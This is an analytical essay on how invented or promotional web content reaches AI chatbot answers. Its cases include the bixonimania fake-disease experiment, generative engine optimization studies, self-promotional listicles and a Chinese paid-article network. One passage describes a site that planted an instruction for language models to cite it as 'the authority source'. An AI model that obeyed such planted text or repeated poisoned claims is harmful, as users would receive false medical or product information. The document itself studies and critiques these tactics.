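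Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some answers Nature collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds Perplexity to the list.

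Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how training data shapes a model, but the timing of the April 2024 answers fits retrieval better. The first blog post was about a month old then, the first preprint was online for only the last five days of the month, and the second preprint can't have contributed. Training almost certainly takes too long to explain such early answers. Answers from 2025 or 2026 could have come through either training or retrieval.

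In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, in the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus. In one sentence of the discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and say that research on the mechanism is under way. The patient data don't depend on this sentence, but it suggests that the researchers hadn't read the preprint they cited, and the journal's reviewers didn't have the sentence removed.

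Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after Nature had contacted the journal. The retraction notice, which Tangermann quotes, refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, three days after the Nature report and almost two years after posting it. Smithsonian magazine confirms that the server took down both preprints.

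In March 2026, a ChatGPT response to Nature described bixonimania as probably a made-up or fringe label, but a response a few days later treated it as a real disease.

### The missing controls

The experiment clearly shows that invented medical claims can reach chatbot answers, since nobody had used the name before the team did. It is much less clear how easily this happens. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They named bixonimania only after she ruled these out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. The published accounts don't give the number of conversations the team ran or the share in which a chatbot named the disease.

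The team also didn't test a comparison term, such as a second invented disease that appeared nowhere online. Chatbots sometimes produce a plausible definition for a name that appears in none of their sources, so they may answer a direct question about bixonimania confidently whether or not anyone has published on it. This concern is weaker where a chatbot supplied the name or mentioned blue light unprompted.

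The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the blog posts from that of the preprints, because both used the same name. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blogs to matter more and was surprised by how much influence the preprints had. She also thinks the Cureus article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. Both are reasonable guesses, but testing them would take at least three invented names: one that appears only in blogs, one only in preprints and one nowhere. Without that comparison, nobody can tell from bixonimania whether academic formatting makes a model more likely to accept a claim or whether any page would have the same effect when a subject has no other sources.

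### Vultifrine, a test by a practitioner

Indiana Aflalo, who practises generative engine optimization, tried something similar with a site about "vultifrine", a fictional cosmetic ingredient. Aflalo describes the method in *Getting Your Site Cited by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini*. The site's code labelled its owner as a research organisation and its pages as scholarly articles and datasets. A file for language models contained an instruction to cite the site as "the authority source". Aflalo also invented a uniquely named purity index, so that any answer mentioning it would have to rely on the site.

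After 24 days, Aflalo counted 20 citations from ChatGPT and 18 from Perplexity. Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat gave none, although the article's title names two of the three. Aflalo blames the small index of Brave Search, which the article describes as the search engine behind Claude and Le Chat. He says Gemini cites only pages that rank in Google's top five results. The article doesn't test either explanation.

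At the time, Aflalo was leading a contest to get cited for this word, so the article partly advertises its own method. It doesn't report how many questions produced those 38 citations. Aflalo made all the changes at once, so the research labels may have had no effect. For example, Aflalo calls an open licence "the unlock" that lets language models cite data freely, but didn't compare licensed pages with unlicensed ones.

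The zeros are the more useful result because a competitor had no reason to invent them. They suggest that the same site can do well on one answer engine and be absent from another, so it is risky to generalise from a test on a single system. The successes also came on a subject with no real literature, whereas a page about an existing ingredient would have to compete with pages from dermatologists, regulators and manufacturers.

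### What a DOI, a repository and a moderated server certify

Both bixonimania preprints had working DOIs, but a DOI only shows that a work has been registered, which doesn't make its contents correct. Whoever registers a DOI also agrees to keep its link up to date. The first part of the DOI usually identifies the registrant: 10.20944 belongs to Preprints.org, 10.7759 to Cureus and 10.5281 to Zenodo. A reader who sees "10.5281" in a reference list therefore knows that the item was uploaded to an open repository, even if it is cited like a journal article.

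DOIs also keep working after an item is withdrawn, which is one of the most useful things about the system. The DOI of the second bixonimania preprint now leads to a page headed "This preprint has been withdrawn". A PDF saved before the withdrawal has no such notice, and a training set may contain that older version.

A Zenodo page records which files an account uploaded and when, and it keeps earlier versions. This is good evidence in a dispute over who wrote something first. However, Zenodo does not peer-review deposits, and it gives DOIs to the Crimson Hexagonal Archive's deposits whichever of the archive's invented authors they name.

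Zenodo's terms of use describe it as a home for "research, educational and informational content". They make uploaders solely responsible for what they upload, whether a person or a language model wrote it. They also let Zenodo delete or block, without notice, anything it considers inappropriate, which gives its staff grounds to remove an advertisement presented as a dataset. But staff would normally do this after publication, so a deposit's presence online doesn't show that anyone at Zenodo has looked at it.

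Moderated preprint servers are supposed to screen submissions before posting them. Moderators typically check that a submission is on topic, has the parts of a scholarly paper and doesn't break the law or copy other work. They don't check whether the results are true. Preprints.org took ten days to approve the first bixonimania paper and posted the second within two days of submission. It marks papers as not peer-reviewed, and its disclaimer leaves responsibility for statements and data with the authors. These notices are accurate, but readers may still think "approved" means that someone checked the results.

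### arXiv's newer limits

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has tightened its rules as language models have made papers cheaper to write. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof. arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It also pointed out that it had never officially accepted either type, and had let them in at the moderators' discretion.

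Peer review can take many months, so a survey of a fast-moving field may be out of date by the time it appears. Students and independent researchers, who have the least access to conferences, also use position papers to criticise current practice. And the rule doesn't stop machine-written papers that claim to report new results. These are real drawbacks, though authors can still post their work elsewhere, and volunteer moderators can't read everything.

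The rule makes the date and type of an arXiv paper more informative. A computer science survey posted in 2026 should already have passed review somewhere, while one from early 2025 may not have. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers. Rejected surveys probably end up on servers with lighter checks, so readers can expect more weak ones there.

In 2026 arXiv added a one-year suspension for authors whose paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a language model's output, such as invented references or a leftover remark from the chatbot. After the suspension, arXiv accepts their papers only if they have passed peer review. Authors may still use language models if they check the output.

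This rule can be hard on co-authors. Someone who contributed one experiment may lose access because a colleague pasted in a bad bibliography, and a year without preprints is a severe penalty for a junior researcher. The opposite objection is that the rule catches only careless authors, since a determined fabricator can run a reference checker before submitting. Still, an invented reference is unusually good evidence because anyone can check whether the article exists. The rule also gives each co-author a reason to read the whole paper. It seems better targeted than the limit on surveys, which also keeps out good work, at least until a journal or conference accepts it.

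### Checking an unfamiliar preprint

The following order puts the quick checks first. A reader can stop as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. **Follow the DOI to the current page.** Look for a withdrawal, a retraction or a newer version. Since April 2026 this has been enough to expose the bixonimania trial, but for nearly two years before that it would have turned up nothing.

2. **Read the methods, funding and acknowledgements.** Anyone who read these sections of the bixonimania trial would have stopped there. In a promotional paper, they are also where a sponsor is most likely to appear.

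3. **Look for the authors and their institution outside the paper.** A researcher without a university post may have a long and traceable record. A university that has no address, staff or students apart from the paper's authors is a different matter.

4. **Open the references behind the main claim.** Check that they exist, that they support the sentence citing them and that their dates make sense. Three or four are usually enough, provided the reader picks the ones the argument needs and skips the general background.

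5. **Compare the numbers with each other and with basic facts.** Group sizes should add up, and units and scales should be real ones. This takes some knowledge of the subject, so it may be the point at which to ask someone who has it.

6. **Read what the citing papers say.** Ignore the total. Set aside citations from the same authors or from documents without a proper publisher, then see whether the remaining papers used or tested the result. Banchhor and colleagues only mentioned bixonimania, so their citation added no evidence that it exists. A lack of citations means little for a paper that is a few weeks old.

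7. **Look for data, code or a repetition by another team.** A careful fabricator can pass the first five checks, and citations are for sale, so a claim that could change someone's medical treatment or savings needs this one. An honest paper can fail it too: a careful preprint on "handover fog" would do so until somebody other than the psychologist had looked for the phenomenon.

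## Estimating how far rewritten text changes an AI answer

The bixonimania team had no comparison term, and Aflalo changed everything on the vultifrine site at once, so neither test shows which features of the text mattered. Laboratory experiments on GEO can isolate them. The experimenter gives a model a question and a set of pages, records the answer, then rewrites one page and asks again with everything else unchanged. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the rewrite caused the difference.

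These experiments are limited because the experimenter gives the model a fixed set of pages, which skips the stage where most real pages drop out. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set as the standard way to compare GEO methods. Rewriting experiments also don't test what happens when people place new pages on outside platforms, a practice *GEOHunter* (2026) documents in China.

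### The 2023 experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the experiment behind the claim that rewriting raises visibility by "up to 40%". They assembled 10,000 questions, including real Google and Bing searches, debate topics, and essay questions from an Oxford college, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. The published results come from 1,000 of these questions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo used the five saved pages to write five answers to each question. A language model then rewrote one randomly chosen page in nine ways, such as adding quotations or statistics, improving fluency, or repeating keywords from the question.

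Their main measure of visibility, position-adjusted word count, weights earlier sentences more heavily:

score of a page = sum, over the sentences citing it, of words in the sentence × e^(−position of the sentence ÷ number of sentences)

The researchers split a sentence's words equally among the pages it cites, then scale the scores so that the five pages add up to 100%. Suppose an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page. A plain word count gives each cited page 25%, but the position-adjusted count gives 35% to the page cited first and about 17% to the page cited last. The researchers assumed that people pay more attention to the start of an answer, but did not test this on readers.

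Before rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that an even split would give. Adding quotations raised the share to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%. A more authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and keyword stuffing, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

"Up to 40%" refers to the rise from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points in the page's share of the answer, or 41% in relative terms. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other four pages lost about two points each on average. The figure doesn't measure whether an engine will find the page, since the model was given all five pages both before and after the rewriting, and it doesn't measure clicks.

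The experiment also did little to ensure that the additions were true, as Martinez points out. In one published example, the rewriting model attributes a figure about Swiss chocolate to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rises by 132%. In another, it adds a claim of a "staggering" 70% increase in robot involvement. The results therefore show how the appearance of evidence changes an answer, whether or not the evidence exists, which is worrying for cases like the supplement seller's invented trial.

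Aggarwal and colleagues repeated part of the test on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%. According to Martinez, the Perplexity test used 200 examples, and the team uploaded the texts as files. The result is useful evidence that a commercial product responds to rewriting, but Perplexity didn't have to find the pages.

### What "visibility" can mean

Martinez recommends reporting seven quantities separately, from whether the engine's search finds a page to what users do after reading the answer. For the payroll company's listicle, they would answer these questions:

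| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | How often does the engine's search return the listicle? |
| Exposure | Does the listicle reach the model, and how near the top of the supplied pages? |
| Citation | Does the answer cite it? |
| Prominence | How much of the answer cites it, and how early? |
| Absorption | Does the answer take facts, wording or structure from it? |
| Fidelity | Does the listicle support the statements that cite it? |
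| Behaviour | Do users click the link or buy the product? |

Position-adjusted word count measures prominence. A page can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an answer might cite a listicle but get its prices wrong, or copy its ranking without linking to it.

Martinez finds strong evidence that changing a page the model already has can change how the model uses it. But none of the techniques in the 45 studies showed a stable, long-term effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what users do afterwards. Very few studies tested the whole process, so rewriting might still help, but a consultant who promises lasting discovery is going beyond the research.

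The same distinction matters for the "AI visibility scores" that some tools calculate from a page's text. In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026), Bajemon and Rochet tested ten current engines and found that scores calculated without reference to the user's question predict citation only weakly. Tannenbaum adds in *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) that even a good measure of how well a page fits a question does not show whether a particular engine will retrieve it.

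### Weaker results, and what happens when rivals rewrite too

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the 2023 rewrites, and some new ones, on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. It covered product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books) and question answering (web questions, news and debates). It measured citation rank, or how early the answer first cites a page compared with the other pages.

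Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, none of them in question answering. No method worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in 2023, moved pages down by an average of 0.8 places on debate questions.

The largest significant gain came from adding a summary written for language models to the top of a retail product's description, an idea taken from llms.txt files. This moved the product up by 0.36 places on average. Most products (61%) stayed where they were, while 26% rose and 13% fell. Listing the unchanged description first among the documents given to the model moved the product up by 2.77 places, so the order in which a search system supplies pages can matter far more than their style.

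Puerto and colleagues also let several sellers use the same method at once. The average gain shrank as more sellers joined in, and approached zero when all of them used it, as one would expect, since only one product can come first.

Publishers who leave their pages unchanged can lose some of their share of an AI answer when rivals rewrite theirs. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, used the 2023 questions and had up to four of the five pages rewritten. An unaltered page's average share of the answer fell from 20.0% when no rival pages were rewritten to 18.0% across the levels of competition they tried. An honest publisher may therefore feel pressure to optimize just to keep its share, even though the five pages together gain nothing.

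Low-ranked pages may gain more from rewriting. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility on average, and the top page lost 30%. They see this as a way for small businesses to compete with large ones. That's plausible, though a page may rank fifth for good reasons. The percentages also probably exaggerate the change, because a page with a small share of the answer can double it by gaining one sentence.

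### Experiments that set out to manipulate rankings

Some researchers study sellers who use any available means to raise a product in a model's ranking. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products. The strongest method moved 24% of the items into first place on the main model tested. Gains were much smaller on GPT-4o-mini.

Nimase and colleagues also found that the size of a reported effect depends heavily on how the experimenter measures it. On their scale, 1 means moving from last place to first and 0 means no movement. One method's texts scored 0.25 under its developers' evaluation script but only 0.05 under the shared script. The scripts differed in several ways, including the wording of the request and the treatment of product order, and the researchers didn't determine which differences mattered.

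These are risks for a system that has already received the manipulated text. Martinez makes this point about CORE, another 2026 study with high reported success. CORE gave the model a fixed list of ten products, so the results reveal little about how often a manipulated product would make the list.

### How the positive and negative findings fit together

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. If added quotations lead a model to write two sentences instead of one from a page, the page's share of the answer rises, but its citation rank may not change. Puerto and colleagues give this explanation, but they also argue that the position-adjusted figures from 2023 support their negative result, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 19.3% to 27.2%.

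When Sourirajan and colleagues repeated the quotation test with the 2023 questions and measure, the relative gain was about 10% on one newer model and 12% on another, compared with the original 41%. Newer models may respond less to this kind of rewriting. But they also told their rewriting model not to invent quotations or sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the newer models.

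More elaborate methods can still produce large gains. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the question and the competing pages before choosing a combination of rewrites, which raised the average share from 20.0% to 32.6%. An automated rating of faithfulness to the original fell from 8.3 to 4.9, though this rating doesn't distinguish invented facts from true additions. The method also had far more freedom to edit than one that only adds quotations. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, warn that such comparisons can make a method look better only because it had more freedom to edit.

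The most important difference between experiments is whether they include the search step. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced AutoGEO, which learns an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match. When the engine was given a fixed set of pages, AutoGEO beat the strongest 2023 method in the comparison by up to 51%. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) then tested it in a simulated engine that searched 171,003 web documents, ranked the results and passed the top ten to GPT-5 mini. Rewriting a page's main text with AutoGEO lowered its chance of being cited from 50% to 39%, while adding quotations instead lowered it to 47%.

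The rewritten pages often failed to reach the model. Kim and colleagues used a keyword search, and some rewrites replaced the words people type with rarer ones, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping". AutoGEO made pages much longer, which diluted their keywords. The average loss at this stage was 9% with the keyword search and 2% with a search method that compares meanings. Every test page also started in the top ten, so at that cutoff a rewritten page could only stay in or drop out. The experiment therefore probably makes rewriting look somewhat worse than it would for a typical page.

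Rewriting can still help across the whole process. Kim and colleagues raised the citation rate to 58% by adding key names and numbers to titles and headings and putting the main claim at the start of the text.

A made-up example shows how the stages combine. Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 2% of relevant questions and cites it in 20% of those cases. Rewriting raises the second figure to 28%:

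- before: 2% × 20% = 0.40% of questions
- after: 2% × 28% = 0.56% of questions

This is a 40% relative gain, but only 16 extra citations per 10,000 questions. If the rewriting also reduced retrieval from 2% to 1.4%, the gain would disappear. Doubling retrieval to 4% without changing the text would raise the overall citation rate to 0.80%, more than the rewriting achieved.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of relevant pages received no citation. They compared 949 uncited pages with cited rivals and attributed 66% of the failures to content that didn't fit the question, such as a British page on tax deadlines when the user asked about American ones. They attributed 24% to technical faults and only 5% to poor presentation. Repairing the specific fault changed about 5% of the text and raised citation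 rates by a relative 15–40%. General-purpose rewriting made some niche pages less likely to be cited.

These findings are fairly good news for the bakery, which can gain by answering likely questions clearly on a page that software can read. They are less reassuring about a fabricator, who can answer the same questions just as directly.

### A minimum test

Suppose the payroll company adds customer quotations to its listicle and claims that AI answers now favour it. A fair test would compare answers to the same questions with the old and new versions of the listicle. It would need at least repeated runs, paraphrased questions, unchanged controls and competing pages.

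Each question needs repeated runs because answers vary even when nobody has edited anything. Martinez suggests starting with seven or eight runs per question, then continuing until the estimate is precise enough for the decision. The runs should cover several days and each engine of interest. Tannenbaum of Aiso Boost, a firm that monitors AI citations, tracked 15 questions about AI-visibility software. For the same question and engine, the pages cited on consecutive days overlapped by 33% on average. ChatGPT and Google cited no page in common on any of the 11 questions that allowed a comparison.

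Each question needs three to five wordings, because a small change in wording can alter what the engine searches for. Some questions should be kept from the person rewriting the page, since otherwise the company may learn only that it can write a page to fit one sentence.

The controls should include the old listicle and some similar pages that nobody edits. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimized some pages, but visits to the pages left alone grew 3.5-fold over the same period. Much of the increase probably came from ChatGPT's own growth. A third version of the listicle, with ordinary text of the same length in place of the quotations, would show whether any effect comes from the quotations or just from the extra words. If the tester supplies the pages directly, they should randomize the order, given how much position affected the results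 of Puerto and colleagues.

The test also needs the rival pages that a real search would return. The tester can then apply the same rewriting to a quarter of them, then half, then all. A gain that disappears when rivals copy the method is much less useful to the company, and it does not help users judge which payroll tool is better.

Asking 20 questions in four wordings, eight times per wording, would give 640 answers per version on one engine. That may be enough to study citation after retrieval. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 440 answers per version. Detecting the overall rise from 0.40% to 0.56% would require about 29,000, which helps explain why researchers so often skip the search stage. The actual requirements are higher, because repeated answers to one question resemble each other and so add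 less information than answers to different questions.

It takes less work to measure retrieval and citation separately, then multiply the two rates. The tester must keep the answers in which the engine didn't search or cited nothing, since dropping them would inflate the result. The tester must also repeat the test when the engine changes its model. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that ChatGPT rewrote users' questions differently before searching depending on the model setting, so a new version may not retrieve a page that the previous one did.

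## Estimating how often promotional pages reach AI answers in practice

As a test for the BBC in February 2026, Thomas Germain published a joke ranking called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put himself in first place. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within a day, and Google copied the text almost word for word in both the Gemini app and its AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

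This is close to the easiest possible case because, as with bixonimania, nobody else had written about the subject. Futurism explains that the trick targets questions a model can't answer from its training data, so the system searches the web and finds a single relevant page with nothing to contradict it. Germain also made up a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI Overview described Germain's fictional officers in Portland and Miami.

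When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot dog ranking with herself on top, the AI answer still named Germain. He told Scientific American that his page probably had an advantage because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated its claims, even though the BBC article said they were false. His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about a single failed attempt.

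The false answers didn't last. When Gizmodo asked, Google's overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. When pressed for real information, ChatGPT traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source". Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had stepped in. Another possible explanation is that the engines had started to find news coverage of the hoax.

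### The invented wristband on Chinese television

A demonstration in China tested a fictitious product in a category with real competitors. It was made for the 2026 edition of China Central Television's annual 15 March gala, which exposes companies that cheat consumers. An industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 in a single afternoon, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that he used specialised software to generate more than ten fake articles about the wristband, and that two AI models ranked it highly within days.

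The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot told people shopping for a smart wristband about the Apollo-9's invented "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life".

People have written a great deal about real smart wristbands, so a lack of other sources explains this result less well than it explains the hot dog result. But a television producer is likely to broadcast an attempt that worked, so the demonstration shows that a handful of articles can be enough to reach AI answers, but not how often this happens.

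### What marketing companies have measured

To estimate a rate, someone has to ask AI search engines many realistic questions and record which pages they cite. Most people who have done this are marketers, and they mainly ask for the "best" product in a category. Their figures therefore describe what shoppers see and can't be applied to questions about history or physics.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) tracked 232,000 citations and 13,000 listicles over 12 weeks from December 2025 to February 2026. Wells is a researcher at Peec AI, which sells AI search analytics to marketing teams. The citations came from six engines' answers to requests for software recommendations that didn't name a brand. About 11% of them led to a listicle in which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. Wells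 doesn't give separate rates for Copilot, Gemini and AI Overviews, but at least one of them must be above 11% for the overall rate to be that high.

The 11% seems to be a share of citations to listicles, although Wells presents it as a share of all citations in AI search. Each week's sample consisted of the 1,000 listicles that the engines retrieved most. If listicles received a third of all citations, the self-promotional ones would receive less than 4%. However, Wells identified self-promotion by matching a website's name with the brands on its list, which misses companies that pay another website to rank them first.

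One prolific publisher might account for much of the gap between ChatGPT and its rivals, so ChatGPT's low rate doesn't necessarily mean that it filters out self-promotion. Wells notes that pages from Zapier, a software company, made up about 1% of the URLs ChatGPT used and about 8% of those used by other platforms, a difference roughly as large as the whole gap.

### The Ahrefs experiment

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, promoted two of its own products through 34 listicles, reviews and opinion pieces on five websites. Some promoted a new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and others promoted Brand Radar, a tool that tracks AI answers. Ahrefs used Brand Radar to collect 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between 7 February and 31 May 2026.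 The article also teaches readers to use the tool this way, so it is partly an advertisement.

The pages seem to have helped the little-known conference. Makosiewicz looked for combinations of question and engine in which Evolve had not appeared during the six days before the first pages went live. Evolve later appeared in 72 of these, and 82% of the new mentions came in answers that cited one of the company's pages. For Ahrefs, an established brand, the figure was only 6%.

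Results varied by engine and by question. On one question, Evolve went from almost never appearing in Copilot's answers to appearing in 39% of them in March, 57% in April and 65% in May. Its rate in Perplexity's answers barely changed, and it never appeared in ChatGPT's. Across all the engines, Evolve appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences but only 15.8% of those about the best marketing conferences, a much broader category.

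Ahrefs had no control conference, and its six-day baseline was short. If an engine names an event in 10% of its answers, six daily answers will miss it about half the time, so a few of the 72 gaps would probably have filled anyway. Copilot's increase is too large for this to explain, but a real conference may also attract coverage from other people as its date approaches.

The promotion often backfired. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% left out the conference and recommended competing events. When an engine retrieved such a page without citing it, the answer left out the conference 74% of the time. Only 11% of answers citing a page about the Ahrefs tool left out Ahrefs, but engines often named Ahrefs anyway, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the tool's pages were more persuasive.

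Citations were also intermittent. In about a quarter of cases, an engine cited a page once for a given question and never again. Between its first and last citation, a page appeared on only about one in three of the days checked. A consultant who shows a client one screenshot of a citation may therefore overstate how often the page is cited.

### Lily Ray's study of Google

The SEO consultant Lily Ray, who gave Germain the tip behind his test, found a similar pattern in Google's AI Overviews. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she chose 100 business queries, such as "best survey software", and compared the answers on three dates between 15 April and 8 June 2026. Eighty of the queries produced an AI Overview. These answers cited 323 self-promotional listicles, and in 224 cases (69%) Google did not recommend the company that published the list.

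One query was for the best learning management system for selling courses. Google repeatedly cited a list in which Oasis LMS ranked itself first, then recommended four of the competitors on that list.

Ray's clients include companies that lost Google traffic in early 2026 after publishing many such pages, which gives her a professional interest in the subject. Her data came from Brand Radar, the tool Ahrefs used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

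Ray believes that Google has changed its system to separate the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. Her data can't establish this, because they begin in April and don't show what Google did before any change. A simpler explanation is that the model may prefer products named by several pages. If five payroll companies each publish a list with their own product first and the market leader second, the leader is on all five lists, while each publisher might be only on its own. The model would then pick the leader, even with no rule against self-promotion.

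These cases also don't establish that the listicles helped the publishers' rivals. For example, Google recommended Asana and Monday for project management, but it probably would have done so without using a smaller competitor's list.

### Citation, mention and recommendation

Besides citing a page, an engine may name the company behind it in the answer or recommend the company as a good choice.

An answer might cite the payroll company's listicle for a competitor's price and say nothing about the company itself. It might name the company without citing any page, because the model learned the name in training. It might also name the company to warn people about it. In *GEOHunter*, a study of paid promotion in China, 19 of 25 answers about whether one stock-advice firm was reliable mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. A tool that only counts mentions would record all 19 as visibility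 for the firm.

Wells measured citations, Makosiewicz compared citations with mentions, and Ray compared citations with recommendations, so their percentages measure different things. Suppose an engine cites the payroll company's listicle in 10% of relevant answers and leaves the company out of 69% of those. The engine then both cites the listicle and recommends the company in about 3% of relevant answers, and it would have made some of those recommendations without the listicle.

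### How GEOHunter traced a paid network

Paid articles under other names are much harder to find than self-promotional listicles on a company's own website, which are fairly easy to spot. For a study published in November 2026, the *GEOHunter* researchers therefore ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and on the news platform 360kuai, so the researchers knew that the two accounts that posted them published paid promotion.

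They then collected the other articles from these accounts and used a language model to pick out the names of likely clients. After discarding well-known brands and generic names, they searched the platforms for the remaining names to find more accounts. Each account they accepted could supply new client names for the next round. They also searched Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

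The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published an article in 2025 or later and met at least one of these conditions:

- it promoted at least two clients;
- it shared an identical or very similar title with another account promoting the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This rule identified 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts. They classified 466,357 of these accounts' articles as "placements", meaning paid promotion.

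One annotator checked the rule by reading the article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts, and judged that 65 belonged to the network and 7 were ordinary accounts. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts and 5 of the 7 ordinary ones. Its precision was therefore 92.3%, only slightly higher than the 90.3% it would have scored by accepting every account in the sample. The test shows that the rule finds most network accounts, but provides very little evidence of how well it excludes ordinary ones.

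The number of placements is also inferred. Only 11% name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest using the title's wording, a trained classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Some labels may be wrong and the search missed some accounts, so the true total could be higher or lower.

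The evidence for coordination is much stronger than the evidence about any single account. For 98 of 175 clients on Bilibili, accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks significantly more often than chance would predict. The pattern held when the researchers removed accounts that had qualified only by posting on the same day as others. Many accounts had names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, but they had almost no audience (a median of 9 followers on Bilibili), so their articles are very unlikely to have been meant for followers.

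### What nine engines did with the network's articles

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine engines questions that the network's articles were written to answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They put nine product and service questions to each engine, usually three times, and could open 1,580 of the different pages that the engines cited. How many of these came from the network depends on the definition:

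- **Strict (4.5%):** an account in the network published the page.
- **Extended (7.2%):** this adds pages whose titles match a network article for the same client, and pages with a network account's name in the byline.
- **Broad (20%):** this adds any page that names the client.

The broad figure includes honest reviews and ordinary news about the clients, so it is an upper limit. The strict figure misses articles copied to another website.

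The table gives the share of cited pages under each definition. The last two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions and show how often each engine named the network's client and a leading brand in the same category.

| Engine | Strict | Extended | Broad | Named client | Named leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
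| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin stands out, apparently because it draws heavily on Baijiahao, which has the same owner. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could tie to the network by author or title, so its 16% might consist entirely of genuine coverage. The researchers tested older ChatGPT and Gemini models through APIs. The ChatGPT models date from 2024, and the versions people were using in October 2026 may behave differently.

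The 4.5% to 20% range applies only to questions the network was trying to influence. The share across all questions people ask is presumably far smaller.

### Why the naming rates don't show an effect

For the 14 additional questions, the researchers chose clients with sustained campaigns. Eight engines gave 334 usable answers, which named the client in 52% of cases and the category leader in 68%. These figures alone may not show that paid articles give an obscure brand most of the visibility of a market leader.

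That conclusion would require knowing how often the engines would have named the same clients without the articles. Comparing clients with the category leader doesn't show this, because the leader is a different company with its own reputation. A client may already have good products and genuine reviews, and a firm that pays for GEO may also pay for ordinary advertising, so the comparison could overstate the articles' effect. It could also understate the effect if companies tend to buy these services because engines rarely name them.

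Other comparisons in the study have the same problem. In the earlier set of questions, an engine named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, and in 15% of those that didn't. Paid articles could produce this difference, but so could fame, because well-known brands appear on more pages and in more answers.

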